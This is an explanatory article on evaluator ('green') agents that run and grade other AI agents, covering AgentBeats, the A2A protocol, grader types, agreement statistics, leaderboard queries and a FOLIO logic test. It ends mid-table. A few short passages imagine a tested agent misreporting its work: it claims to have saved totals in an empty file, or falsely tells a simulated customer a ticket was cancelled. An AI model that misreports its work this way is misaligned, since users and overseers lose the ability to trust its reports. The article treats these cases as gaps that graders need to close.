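# Using one AI agent to run and grade tests of another: the green-agent and white-agent pattern

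## What an evaluator agent does

An evaluator agent is a program that tests another AI agent. It sets a task, follows the agent's work, and produces a score. Developers often call the evaluator the green agent and the agent under test the white or purple agent. These colour names come from AgentBeats, an open platform for agent evaluation. Agents need this kind of test because much of their work ends up in files, databases and running programs rather than in the text of a reply.

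For example, a weather office might want to know whether an agent can add up its rainfall records. The evaluator creates a container (an isolated software environment) and copies in a file with one month of daily readings from ten stations. It then asks the agent to calculate each station's total, counting any duplicated row only once, save the totals in a new file and write a short note on problems in the data. The agent has twenty minutes. The evaluator checks every thirty seconds whether the agent has finished, which it does after six minutes. The evaluator collects the file and the note, compares the totals with a reference list, scores the note against a rubric (a written list of criteria) and writes a report: nine totals out of ten correct, three points out of four for the note, six minutes, no errors. Then it deletes the container.

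An agent is a language model with code that lets it act over several steps, such as running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets developers compare agents on the same work. A harness is the code around a model or agent that feeds it tasks, runs its tools and collects its output. Older benchmarks usually came with their own harness, and *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes how this tied both the code that ran the test and the code that judged it to that one harness. An evaluator agent is a separate program that runs and judges the test, communicating with the tested agent through a common interface.

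### Names for the two agents

The names for these agents have changed several times in about a year. In November 2025 OUNLP (2025), a lab taking part in an AgentBeats competition, described a green agent that loads tasks and runs the checks, and a white agent that does the work. On 18 February 2026 Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of the competition's organisers, announced a "Purple Agent Competition". The AgentBeats tutorial also uses purple for every participant, and mentions red and blue only for attackers and defenders in security games. Berkeley RDI's *AgentCTF × AgentXploit* (2026), a hacking contest with a deadline in March 2026, still told entrants to put their code in a folder called "white_agent".

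The same two roles also have names that don't use colours. An AgentBeats overview calls them "assessor" and "assessee" agents. *AgentBeats* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), the June paper on the platform, uses "judge agents" and "subject agents", while *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, uses "assessor agents". "Judge agent" can be confusing because it means the entire evaluator, whatever its grading method, whereas "agent-as-a-judge" in the literature on grading means only a model that investigates before it scores. The terms "evaluator agent" and "tested agent" avoid this confusion and leave "agent judge" free for the narrower meaning.

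### Running the test and grading it

The evaluator in the rainfall test did two jobs, orchestration and grading. Orchestration is creating the container, sending the task, keeping time, waiting and collecting the files. Grading is turning those files into a score. Neither job requires a language model. In this example, a short loop of ordinary code could handle all the orchestration, and a numerical comparison could grade the totals, but a model or a person would have to read the note. A model could also take over part of the orchestration, for example by playing a customer whose replies depend on what the tested agent has just written. A person can also do both jobs by hand, pasting in the task and reading what comes back.

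The AgentBeats tutorial's example, a debate between two agents, separates running the test from grading it. The evaluator alternates turns between the debaters and forwards each reply as a progress update. After the debate, it has a language model judge which side argued better. OUNLP planned an evaluator with the same structure but a very different grader. The agent being tested turns a screenshot of a web page into working code. The evaluator then checks whether the code is valid, whether the layout matches and how closely the rendered page resembles the screenshot, all of which ordinary code can compute.

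A grading mistake leaves the tested agent's work intact, so the tester can correct the grader and score the saved files again. An orchestration mistake, such as a time limit that is too short or a file left over from an earlier run, changes the work, so the tester has to run the test again. The AgentBeats tutorial therefore requires every agent to start each test from a fresh state.

### How A2A carries a task from one agent to the other

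If different teams build the evaluator and the tested agent, the two programs need an agreed way to hand over work. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for this. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). During a test, the evaluator is the client, A2A's term for the program that sends work, and the tested agent is the server, which receives it.

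The exchange begins with the agent card, a structured text file that the tested agent publishes at a fixed path on its web domain. The card lists the agent's name, its skills, the addresses where it accepts requests, the protocol version used at each address and the security requirements. It also states whether the agent supports the optional ways of reporting progress.

The evaluator then sends a message with one or more parts, each containing text, raw file data, a link or structured data. The tested agent can answer a simple request immediately with a message, or it can open a task. If it opens a task, it generates an identifier, which the evaluator includes in any later query about the task.

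By default, the call that sends the message does not return until the task has finished or paused. Ghumare considers this sensible for a five-second answer and bad for a twenty-minute job. An evaluator that runs long tests has to set an option called `returnImmediately`. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is inconsistent about the default, since its description of the operation requires an immediate return but its section on settings makes waiting the default. Google Cloud's reference documentation, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, also lists waiting as the default.

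A task is always in one of nine states. In the protocol each name carries the prefix `TASK_STATE_`, and "canceled" has a single l.

| State | Meaning | What an evaluator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| SUBMITTED | The agent has acknowledged the task | Wait |
| WORKING | The agent is processing the task | Wait and keep time |
| INPUT_REQUIRED | The agent has paused and needs more information | Answer, or apply a rule set in advance |
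| AUTH_REQUIRED | The agent has paused and needs authentication | Supply access, or end the run |
| COMPLETED | The agent reports success | Collect the results and grade them |
| FAILED | The task ended with an error | Record the error |
| CANCELED | The task stopped before completion | Record who stopped it and why |
| REJECTED | The agent declined the task | Record the refusal |
| UNSPECIFIED | The state is unknown | Ask again, or treat it as a fault |

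The tested agent reports these states about itself, so COMPLETED means that the agent has stopped and considers the job done. The rainfall totals may still be wrong. Whoever writes the benchmark must decide how to score the three other final states (FAILED, CANCELED and REJECTED), because the protocol has no rule for this. An agent that solves eight tasks out of ten and crashes on the other two scores 80 per cent if a crash counts as a wrong answer and 100 per cent if the benchmark leaves crashed runs out.

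INPUT_REQUIRED raises a similar problem. OUNLP wanted its tested agent to be able to ask clarifying questions before it wrote the final code. Answering such questions makes the task easier, so the evaluator has to give every agent the same help. The client can request cancellation when a time limit expires, but the specification does not guarantee that the request will succeed. An evaluator that enforces time limits strictly needs its own way to stop the work, such as shutting down the container.

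What the task produces comes back as artifacts, which consist of the same kinds of parts as messages. The totals file and the note in the rainfall test would be two artifacts. To find out when they are ready, the evaluator can choose between three methods:

- Polling: the evaluator asks for the task's status at intervals. Polling works with every A2A agent and through strict firewalls, at the price of wasted requests and some delay. With a thirty-second interval, a finished task can go unnoticed for almost thirty seconds, which matters if the benchmark also scores speed. PRBench, which tests agents on reproducing physics results, uses polling.
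- Streaming: the evaluator keeps a connection open, and the agent sends each change of state and each piece of an artifact as it happens. If the connection drops, the evaluator can subscribe to the task again, provided that the task is still running.
- Push notification: the evaluator registers a web address, and the agent sends updates there. Neither side has to hold a connection open for hours, but the evaluator must be reachable from outside and, as Ghumare warns, should expect some updates to arrive twice.

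Streaming and push notification are available only if the agent card declares them.

Systems from 2025 often use older names for A2A methods and task states. A comparison by the Agentic AI Foundation, which has hosted A2A since August 2026, lists `tasks/send` and `message/send` as older names for version 1.0's `SendMessage`. It also lists the older task states "submitted", "working" and "completed", which have prefixes in version 1.0.

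Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers offer tools and data to an AI application, whereas A2A lets one independent agent delegate work to another. In an example from *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026), a restaurant's agent orders ingredients from suppliers' agents through A2A and reads its own stock list through MCP. Both protocols support polling, though in MCP it is part of an optional extension for long-running operations.

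A2A is designed to treat the remote agent as opaque. The client receives a card, a task identifier, a series of states and some artifacts, but cannot see the agent's tools, memory or plan. An evaluator that relies on A2A alone can therefore grade only what the tested agent returns. To check anything else, it needs another source of evidence, such as access to the container or a log that the tested agent cannot edit.

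### Four kinds of grader and what each can observe

A fixed script applies the same written rules on every run and calls no model. It can open files, query a database or run the tested agent's code, but it checks only the places its author specified. If the rainfall agent saves correct totals under a slightly different file name, a strict script finds nothing and gives zero. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes rule-based metrics as efficient and reproducible, but suited to tasks whose target can be defined formally.

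A model judge is a language model that scores a piece of work from its text in one call. You and colleagues express this as

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C),$$

where $x$ is the work, $C$ is the material that comes with it (a rubric, a reference answer, perhaps part of a log) and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. Everything the judge can observe is in $x$ and $C$. Suppose that the rainfall agent writes "I have saved all ten totals" and the file is in fact empty. A model judge that receives only the note has no way to discover this. You and colleagues point out a related gap in knowledge: a judge may have to decide whether a drug dosage matches current prescribing information when neither the supplied text nor the model's training contains the answer.

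An agent judge can go and look. It is a model that opens files, runs code and reads logs over several steps before it scores. You and colleagues describe the process as a loop, which in simplified notation is

$$q_t \sim \pi(h_t), \qquad r_t = \mathrm{run}(q_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \cup \{(q_t, r_t)\}, \qquad \hat{y} = g(h_T).$$

At step $t$, the judge has a record $h_t$, which contains the work and everything the judge has found so far. Its policy $\pi$ selects a check $q_t$. The judge runs the check and adds $q_t$ and the result $r_t$ to its record. After the last step, $T$, the function $g$ turns the accumulated findings into a verdict. The order of the checks can be fixed in advance or depend on earlier results. Asking a model for the same overall score five times and taking a vote does not fit this description, because none of the calls obtains new evidence.

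The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate a computer through its screen, gives the example of exporting a document as a PDF. After the tested agent stops, the agent judge checks that the PDF exists, opens it and compares its contents with the source. The developers chose this method because dedicated checks are hard to write when success depends on content, presentation or the internal state of a particular application. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agent judges, tests the corresponding skills of gathering evidence, inspecting the state of the environment and auditing the record of the tested agent's actions.

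Giving an agent judge more access does not always make its grades more accurate, because it can open the wrong file or stop too early. You et al. compared five such judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. Those benchmarks mostly test preferences between answers, so the results tell us little about how well a judge searches for missing evidence.

Human graders can use any of these sources if they have the access and the time, and they can also notice that the task itself is faulty. You et al. call human judgement the reference standard for evaluation, but note that it is slow and expensive and that graders disagree with one another. Human graders are also limited by what they can access, so a person who sees only the rainfall agent's note has no more information about the empty file than the model judge had.

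### Repeatability, agreement and validity

Repeatability is whether the same grader gives the same work the same score each time. To measure it, a tester saves one finished piece of work and has the grader score it several times. Repeating the entire test also brings in variation from the tested agent, which will probably produce different work the second time. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists the prompt, random sampling of the model's output, tool versions and gradual changes in the environment as causes of such variation. An agent could therefore score 70 on one run and 80 on the next even if the grader always gives the same work the same score.

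Agreement is whether different graders give the same work the same score. A plain percentage can flatter them. Imagine two graders who each pass one submission in ten, entirely at random. They will agree on $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$, or 82 per cent of submissions, without having looked at any. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

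where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. The two random graders get a kappa of about 0, and graders who always agree get 1.

Validity is whether the score measures what it is meant to measure, and neither of the other two properties guarantees it. Suppose one station's file in the rainfall test contains the same 18-millimetre reading twice. The task tells the agent to count duplicates once, which gives a total of 100 millimetres, but the person who prepared the reference list forgot to do so and wrote down 118. Ten agents take the test. Seven add up every row and answer 118, and three follow the instruction and answer 100. The script passes the seven and fails the three, and will do so every time it runs. A model judge working from the same reference list agrees with the script in all ten cases, for a kappa of 1, even though all ten verdicts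 are wrong. A person or an agent judge with access to the raw readings could find the error, but only by recalculating the total instead of relying on the list.

Real graders can have a milder form of the same fault. *An Agentic Approach Towards Replication Package Quality Evaluation* (2026) reports on an agent that grades replication packages, the data and code that researchers publish so that others can check a study. Its grades were highly consistent between runs and agreed substantially with manual grading, but it was biased against qualitative research and against packages with an unusual layout. An overall agreement rate can hide such a bias when most packages are conventional, so a tester has to calculate agreement separately for each type of work.

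## AgentBeats: benchmarks packaged as agents

The Berkeley team behind AgentBeats wants benchmarks to run as evaluator agents because it sees three faults in how developers test agents now. The benchmarks it cites in the AgentBeats overview include SWE-bench, in which agents fix bugs in real software, and OSWorld, in which they operate a desktop computer.

The team first objects that most benchmarks come with a fixed harness, the code that runs around the model. A developer can swap one language model for another by changing a name, but cannot easily test an agent that has its own control loop or divides its work among several models. This limitation matters because the harness may affect scores substantially. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited 254 published SWE-bench submissions in *Coding Agents Have Converged* and found that the same model's score varied by up to 29.8 percentage points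 across harnesses. The thirty best entries were within 8.8 points of one another. The audit compared existing submissions without running any models, so other differences between entries may explain part of the 29.8 points.

A fixed harness is useful for comparing models because they all run inside the same code, so a difference in score comes from the model. AgentBeats tests the whole agent. A buyer can use its scores to tell which product works better, but not whether the model or the surrounding code is responsible.

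The second complaint is that developers may have to adapt an agent ten times to test it on ten benchmarks. The third is that these adaptations can make the tested agent different from the deployed one. For example, a support assistant might normally search its company's documents with its own tools. If the developers replace those tools with a benchmark's commands, the score measures a version that no customer will use.

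The team proposes agentified agent assessment (AAA), in which the benchmark runs as an evaluator agent. The evaluator and the agent being tested use A2A to exchange tasks and MCP to reach tools. According to Liu, Tu and colleagues, AAA needs only one interface, while conventional benchmarking needs one for the benchmark and another for the agent.

The overview's claim that AAA "directly reflects production-level performance" is too strong. Much of a deployed assistant's usefulness may come from what it remembers about its customers, and AgentBeats removes that memory by requiring a fresh state for each test. The test tasks may also differ from the customers' real requests. AAA removes one cause of the mismatch between test and production performance, since the agent no longer has to be rewritten for each benchmark, but these other causes remain.

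### The cost of connecting agents to benchmarks

Suppose ten teams each want to test an agent on the same ten benchmarks. If every benchmark has its own interface, the teams may have to write 100 adapters, one for each pair of agent and benchmark. With a shared interface, each agent and each benchmark needs only one implementation, for a total of 20. In general, $N$ agents and $M$ benchmarks need up to $NM$ adapters without a shared interface, or $N+M$ implementations with one.

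The saving grows with scale, and there is none in very small cases. Two agents and two benchmarks need four pieces of work either way. One agent and ten benchmarks need ten adapters or eleven implementations, although the agent's developer writes only one of the eleven and the benchmark developers write the rest. The figure of 100 adapters is also an upper limit, since few teams test on every benchmark. If each of the ten agents runs on only five benchmarks, the teams need 50 adapters.

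The calculation assumes that a shared interface removes all the work specific to each pair. Let $r$ be the fraction of an adapter's cost that remains for each pair, and let a shared implementation cost as much as one adapter. The total, measured in adapters, is then

$$N + M + rNM.$$

For ten agents and ten benchmarks, the total is $20 + 100r$. If a tenth of the work for each pair remains, the total is 30, far below 100. If half remains, it is 70, and if four fifths remains, it is 100 and there is no saving. The argument for AAA therefore depends on how much work each pair still needs under the shared protocols.

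*CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem, which it calls an "integration tax". It counts more than 300 benchmarks for agents, many of them little known because they are too hard to set up. It also identifies work that the simple calculation omits. Several evaluation platforms have their own interfaces, so someone has to write connectors to move a benchmark from one platform to another. The paper's proposed standard, also called CUBE, differs from AAA, although the two papers share seven authors.

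### What A2A leaves unstandardised

*Agent Registry*, the front page of AgentBeats, says that any agent can take any assessment "without code modifications". This is plausible for delivering messages, since two agents that support A2A can exchange a task and a result whatever their internal design. But they also have to agree on what the messages contain.

The request that starts an assessment has one field that maps each participant's role to a web address and another that holds settings. Each benchmark's author chooses the role names and the settings. The AgentBeats debate has a "pro_debater" and a "con_debater". The *hepex analysisops benchmark*, on particle physics, has a "white_agent" and settings for task and data folders. The results must be in JSON, a text format for structured data, but the AgentBeats tutorial leaves their structure to the author. The person who runs the test handles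 these differences with a few lines of configuration, and they do not affect the tested agent's code.

Differences in what the tested agent must deliver take more work to handle. *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (2026) describes an evaluator that expects C source files, the name of the main file, a list of dependencies and the command-line arguments. A general-purpose agent can often read such requirements in the task and follow them, which keeps $r$ low, but an agent with a fixed workflow may need new code. Either kind of agent can fail if it solves the problem but returns the solution in the wrong form, and its score then partly measures how well it follows formatting instructions.

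Benchmarks differ even more in the tools they provide. RDI Foundation's *BrowseComp-Plus Green Agent* tests how well agents answer questions that require searching a collection of documents, but it provides no search service while the test runs. The tested agent must supply its own, and a model then judges the final answer. An agent without a search tool cannot usefully take this test, however well it supports A2A. The score reflects both the search tool and the agent's reasoning, which suits a comparison of complete products.

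Setting up a benchmark's environment also takes work, and Lacoste and colleagues compare what four well-known benchmarks require. SWE-bench starts a small container for each task. OSWorld needs a virtual computer with more than 20 gigabytes of memory for each agent. WebArena runs a private copy of several websites that all tasks share. GAIA uses the live internet, and users must build their own tools. Packaging such a benchmark as an evaluator agent helps by moving this work from its users to the person who packages it, but somebody still has to pay for the machines and reset them between runs.

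CUBE standardises more of these details. It extends MCP with commands for resetting a task, taking a step and obtaining the score. Benchmark developers must provide default tools, which researchers can replace, and specify the computing resources the benchmark needs. They must also include a scripted agent and a few tasks with known correct behaviour, so users can check the installation before running expensive tests. CUBE specifies the test environment in detail, whereas AAA mainly specifies how to communicate with the tested agent, which it treats as a finished product. A benchmark developer could combine the two by putting a CUBE environment inside an evaluator agent.

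A2A also seems to leave gaps when used outside testing. The Agentic AI Foundation published an account by a team that uses A2A to pass business users' questions to specialised data agents. The team had to define its own extension to carry the data context that accompanies a question. It would still choose the protocol again, mainly because it can add a new agent without releasing new code.

### A customer-service test, turn by turn

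The sample test in AgentBeats' getting-started guide uses airline customer service, a setting from τ-bench, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can help a customer while following a company's rules. In one of its airline tasks, a customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day, and to cancel and rebook if the flight can't be changed. The airline's rules forbid changing basic-economy tickets or cancelling them more than 24 hours after booking. The tested agent has tools for looking up the customer and for booking, changing and cancelling flights. It isn't told in advance what the customer wants, so it has to ask.

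To answer the agent's questions, RDI Foundation's *Tau2 Green Agent*, an evaluator for the successor benchmark τ²-bench, uses a language model to play the customer. The evaluator passes messages between three parties: the simulated customer, the tested agent and an environment that holds the airline's database, tools and rules. For the flight change, the exchange could run as follows:

1. The simulated customer asks to fly to San Francisco instead.
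2. The tested agent asks for the customer's user name.
3. The customer supplies it, and the agent looks up the reservation.
4. The environment returns a basic-economy ticket that the customer bought three days ago.
5. The agent explains that it can neither change nor cancel the ticket.
6. The customer objects, and the agent has to decide whether to hold to the rules.

The conversation ends when the task is over or after a set number of steps, 200 by default. The evaluator then determines whether the agent succeeded. According to MASEval, a software package with its own version of τ²-bench, the script compares the database after the conversation with the state it should be in. An agent that gives in at step 6 and cancels the ticket leaves the wrong state and fails. An agent that falsely tells the customer it has cancelled the ticket leaves the database unchanged, so this comparison alone would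 not detect the lie.

Unlike in the AgentBeats debate, a model here helps run the test and a script can grade it. Even with scripted grading, the test is not fully repeatable. If the simulated customer leaves out the option of rebooking, the tested agent faces a different task, and the tester has to repeat the conversation.

By default, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the simulated customer. Its temperature, which controls how random its replies are, is set to zero. This makes the replies vary less, but a slightly different question from the tested agent can still change the course of the conversation. Users can choose another model for the customer, so two scores are comparable only if both tests used the same customer model and settings.

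### From container image to leaderboard

To publish such a benchmark on AgentBeats, its author builds a container image, which packages the program with everything it needs to run. The image must start a server that accepts A2A requests. The author uploads the image to GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, then registers it on AgentBeats and receives an identifier. The author also creates a public repository, a shared folder that keeps a history of changes, for the leaderboard's settings and results. The developer of the agent under test builds and registers an image in the same way.

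A file called `scenario.toml` describes each assessment. In the AgentBeats guide's example, it contains the identifiers of the two agents, the keys they need to call a commercial language model, and settings for the domain ("airline") and the number of tasks (three). The user can try the scenario on a local computer first. Uploading the completed file then triggers GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs on GitHub's machines.

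GitHub Actions starts the containers and sends the evaluator its request. The evaluator opens an A2A task, holds the three conversations, reports its progress and returns the results as an artifact. For τ²-bench, the results are the pass rate, a score for each task and the time taken. The workflow converts the artifact into a JSON file and gives the user a link to submit it through a pull request, which is a proposal to add the file to the leaderboard's repository.

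The score does not count until the evaluator's author merges the pull request, which means accepting the proposed change. According to the guide, this step is a check on the quality and reproducibility of submissions. The author can reject a result by leaving it unmerged, and the guide describes no appeal procedure. One person can therefore write the tasks and the grader and also decide which scores appear. This is convenient for a small research benchmark, but it creates a conflict of interest if the author also has an agent on the leaderboard. The repository is public, so outsiders can at least see which results the author has accepted.

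After the merge, GitHub notifies AgentBeats, which runs a database query over the result files and updates the leaderboard. The guide provides a ready-made query, which is worth reading because it determines what the leaderboard measures, although the guide says authors don't need to read it. For each agent, the query keeps only the run with the highest pass rate, breaking ties by shorter time. An agent can therefore improve its position by taking the test repeatedly.

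Suppose that an agent has a 50 per cent chance of passing each task, independently of the others. It will pass all three with a probability of $0.5^3 = 0.125$. If it takes the test ten times and the author merges every result, the probability of at least one perfect run is

$$1 - (1 - 0.125)^{10} \approx 0.74.$$

The agent then has about a three-in-four chance of appearing with a pass rate of 100 per cent. The query also adds up the maximum scores from all ten runs for its "# Tasks" column. If each task is worth one point, the leaderboard would show 30 tasks beside a pass rate based on three.

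The query also doesn't require agents to take the same number of tasks. τ²-bench has 50 airline tasks, according to MASEval, so an agent with three correct answers out of three would rank above one with 48 out of 50. Three tasks make sense in a tutorial, where the aim is to get the software running. For a serious comparison, the author has to require the full set of tasks, keep the model that plays the customer the same for every agent, and either limit the number of attempts or average their scores. AgentBeats lets authors write their own queries, so they can put some of these rules into code.

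The `scenario.toml` file, which the guide calls a full description of the assessment, records which agents took part and with what settings. But if an agent calls a commercial model and the company that runs the model updates or withdraws it, the same file can produce a different score or none at all.

### Operation modes and their trade-offs

Not every developer can put an agent in a public container. Liu, Tu and colleagues therefore identify five operation modes, which aim to make standardised tests workable under real limits on openness, privacy and reproducibility. The conference version, *Position*, lists deployment as the third limit in place of reproducibility. These aims conflict, as several existing ways of running a test illustrate:

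- Public images on GitHub's machines make a test easy for others to repeat. The price is that the developer has to share the agent, and the benchmark's author may have to share the answers. The BrowseComp-Plus evaluator, for example, has its questions and reference answers built into the image, where someone who downloads it might find them.
- A developer can keep the agent on a private server and give the evaluator only its address. The code and prompts then stay secret. But the evaluator cannot confirm which version of the agent replied, whether it started from a fresh state or whether a person helped.
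- A test on the developer's own computer can keep the agent's code and any failed attempts private. It is useful during development, but outsiders have to take the resulting score on trust.
- The organiser can keep the tasks secret and run submitted agents on its own machines. *AssetOpsBench-Live*, a competition platform for industrial agents, does this with confidential scenarios. Participants receive scores and groups of typical errors instead of the full record of what their agent did. This protects the industrial data and makes it harder to tune an agent to particular tasks, but a participant who disputes a verdict has less evidence to work with.

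A company choosing a supplier might accept a private server during early trials but require a controlled container before signing a contract. A leaderboard that mixes these arrangements should label each score with the one used, because the arrangements offer different protection against error and cheating.

### The AgentX–AgentBeats competition

The team tested its approach at scale in a public competition with more than $1 million in prizes and resources, described in Berkeley RDI's *Announcing*. In the first phase, participants built new benchmarks or improved existing ones and packaged them as evaluator agents. In the second, they built agents to take a selection of those benchmarks. Berkeley RDI reports that more than 1,300 teams had joined by 18 February 2026, when the organisers named the first-phase winners.

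The second phase began on 23 February, and the organisers divided it into sprints on different subjects. They planned three sprints and later added a fourth for general-purpose agents. Berkeley RDI extended the fourth sprint's deadline to 2 June. Each agent in that sprint had to take at least five benchmarks from at least three categories, such as games, finance, web browsing, safety, programming and cybersecurity. The judges considered breadth, cost and technical quality as well as scores. Berkeley RDI told entrants to avoid code written for a particular benchmark and tables of special cases.

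This rule tests the claim behind AAA more directly than the earlier sprints did, because an agent that needs special code for every benchmark still relies on adapters, which are now part of the agent. Some teams did well on very different tasks. AgentSWE won the τ²-bench track in the second sprint, as Berkeley RDI reported, and shared second place in programming in the third. Another team, Pegasus, won in cybersecurity and shared first place in agent safety. But the published results are listed by team, and a team may have entered a different agent each time.

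Over five months, the competition attracted 298 evaluator agents in 12 categories and 467 tested agents, according to Liu, Tu and colleagues. They conclude that AAA works for a wide range of benchmarks. The evaluators on the platform's front page do vary widely:

| Evaluator | What the tested agent does | How the evaluator scores it |
|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | Answers 246 questions from scanned US Treasury documents | One verifiable answer per question |
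| build_what_i_mean | Builds block structures from vague instructions | Accuracy of the structure, and how few questions the agent asked |
| Entropic CRMArenaPro | Handles 2,140 customer-database tasks while the database's structure changes | A combination of seven measures, including accuracy, efficiency and recovery from errors |
| minecraft-green-agent | Completes short and long tasks in the game Minecraft | Signals from the game and an analysis of video |

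The variety is good evidence that authors can fit many kinds of test into an evaluator agent. It also means the scores have no common scale, so a 70 on one benchmark can't be compared with a 70 on another.

The competition provides weaker evidence about integration effort. With 298 evaluators and 467 tested agents, there are $298 \times 467 = 139{,}166$ possible pairs, against only 765 implementations of the shared interface. No one needs to run all those pairs, and we can't tell from the number of entries how many would work without further changes. All the participants also had a reason to adopt the format, since the prizes depended on it. A direct test would give similar teams the same agents and benchmarks, have half of them write ordinary adapters and half use A2A, and record the hours each group spent.

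### Comparing coding scores with the public record

Repackaging a benchmark can accidentally change its scores, for example by cutting off a long message, allowing less time or leaving out a file. MASEval's developers warn about this risk in their version of τ²-bench, which they have not yet validated against the original. In a case study on coding agents, Liu, Tu and colleagues report that the agentified tests gave results consistent with published scores.

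The study also produced direct comparisons that were not publicly available. When developers choose their own benchmarks, one company may publish a score only for benchmark A and another only for benchmark B, so readers cannot compare their agents. A shared interface makes it easier to run both agents on both benchmarks.

The Center for AI Safety made a similar check on a different system in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. After fixing several problems in the evaluation software, it reproduced OpenAI's published results for the GPT-5.4 models by running them in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding agent. The same models scored lower in a simpler harness that offered only a command line. A fair check of a repackaged benchmark therefore has to use the same harness as the published result. Otherwise, a difference caused by the harness could look like a fault in the packaging, or hide one.

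Matching total scores is also a fairly coarse test. In the SWE-bench audit, the two leading entries on a 500-task version of the benchmark each solved 396 tasks. Imagine that a repackaged version wrongly fails 20 of an agent's correct solutions and wrongly passes 20 incorrect ones. The total is still 396, although 40 verdicts have changed. Chance variation can hide smaller distortions too. For an agent that solves about 79 per cent of 500 tasks, the standard deviation between repeated runs can be as high as

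$$\sqrt{\frac{0.79 \times 0.21}{500}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 percentage points, if the outcomes of the tasks are independent. A difference of one point between the original and the repackaged score could thus come from the packaging or from luck.

A stronger check would test the evaluator's grading and orchestration separately. To test the grading, a developer can give the same saved solutions to the original grader and the repackaged one and compare their verdicts task by task. If each grader always gives the same verdict on the same solution, any disagreement comes from a difference in grading. To test the orchestration, the developer can run the same agent several times in each version of the benchmark and compare the average scores.

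If the repackaged benchmark passes both checks, users have good reason to believe that the packaging does not distort the results. The original benchmark may still grade incorrectly, and a faithful copy would reproduce its errors. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports on an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, one of the coding benchmarks in the AgentBeats competition. The company Datacurve took a random sample of 30 tasks, ran ten model configurations three times each and had a model judge whether each solution worked. By this measure, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5 per cent of wrong solutions and rejected 24 per cent of correct ones. Datacurve was presenting a rival benchmark, and its figures depend on the accuracy of its model judge.

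If these error rates apply to all tasks, an agent that really solves 60 per cent of them would receive a score of

$$0.60 \times 0.76 + 0.40 \times 0.085 = 0.49.$$

An accurate repackaging would also report 49 per cent, matching the public score exactly. A second agent that really solves 70 per cent would score about 56, so its ten-point lead would shrink to less than seven. The two agents would stay in the right order only because this example gives both the same error rates. If the tests reject one agent's style of solution more often, the worse agent can score higher.

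Even a test that correctly checks whether code works may not measure what users care about. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers of three software projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written changes (pull requests, or PRs). Maintainers decide which changes enter a project, and they could object to poor code quality or damage to other parts of the program as well as to a failed repair. The study found that they would not merge many of the changes that passed SWE-bench's tests. An evaluator agent that reproduced the SWE-bench scores exactly would pass those same changes.

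## A logic test whose evaluator uses fixed rules

Fixed rules should be enough to grade a logic test, because there is much less room for disagreement about whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises than about whether a software repair is good enough to accept. *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents*, a March 2026 study by Zhiyu Ni, Yifeng Xiao and Zheng Liang at the University of California, Berkeley, describes an evaluator agent on AgentBeats that grades with fixed rules instead of a model's judgement.

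The problems come from FOLIO, a collection of more than 1,400 conclusions, each with a set of premises in English. The tested agent must answer TRUE if the premises imply the conclusion, FALSE if they contradict it and UNCERTAIN if they do neither. Students and researchers wrote the problems by hand and translated every sentence into first-order logic, a formal notation for statements about objects and their properties that software can check (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *FOLIO*, 2022).

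### One problem from start to finish

One FOLIO story is about wild turkeys. According to its premises, there are six types of wild turkey, Tom is a wild turkey, and Tom belongs to none of the first five. The conclusion that Tom belongs to the sixth type, the Ocellated, is TRUE. The conclusion that Tom is an Eastern wild turkey, one of the first five, is FALSE. The conclusion that Joey is a wild turkey is UNCERTAIN, because Joey does not appear in the premises.

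The evaluator sends the agent the premises and the first conclusion through A2A and starts a timer. If no answer arrives within the time limit, the evaluator can retry, up to a fixed number of times. It must retry only when a run produced no answer, because an agent that could try again after a wrong label would soon find the right one among the three.

When a reply arrives, the evaluator extracts the label and ignores the reasoning around it. The agent that reasons in plain English is told to put exactly one label on its last line. The evaluator compares the extracted label with the reference label and records both labels, whether they match, the type of any error and the time taken. After the last problem, it adds the overall scores and returns everything as one artifact.

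Extracting the label is the step most likely to go wrong. FOLIO's own paper calls the third label "Unknown", and a strict parser would reject an answer that used that word, even if the agent's logic was right. *PetriBench* (2026), a reasoning benchmark graded by an ordinary script, falls back on the last standalone answer in the text when a reply lacks the required marker. Such a fallback is not enough for some models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), fixed parsing rules failed on 97.6 per cent of the smallest EuroLLM model's replies to one multiple-choice science test, and on 0.1 per cent of the largest model's. The smallest model's score under those rules would barely reflect its knowledge of science.

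### Why the evaluator records different types of failure

The evaluator records a TIMEOUT when the agent takes too long, a RUNTIMEERROR when something crashes and a PARSEERROR when it can't find a label in the reply. Both agents' scores in the study are out of all the problems, so any of these failures costs as much as a wrong answer. The records show what the score hides, as in this invented example of two agents that each take 100 problems:

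| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong label | 27 | 6 |
| TIMEOUT | 2 | 14 |
| RUNTIMEERROR | 0 | 3 |
| PARSEERROR | 1 | 7 |

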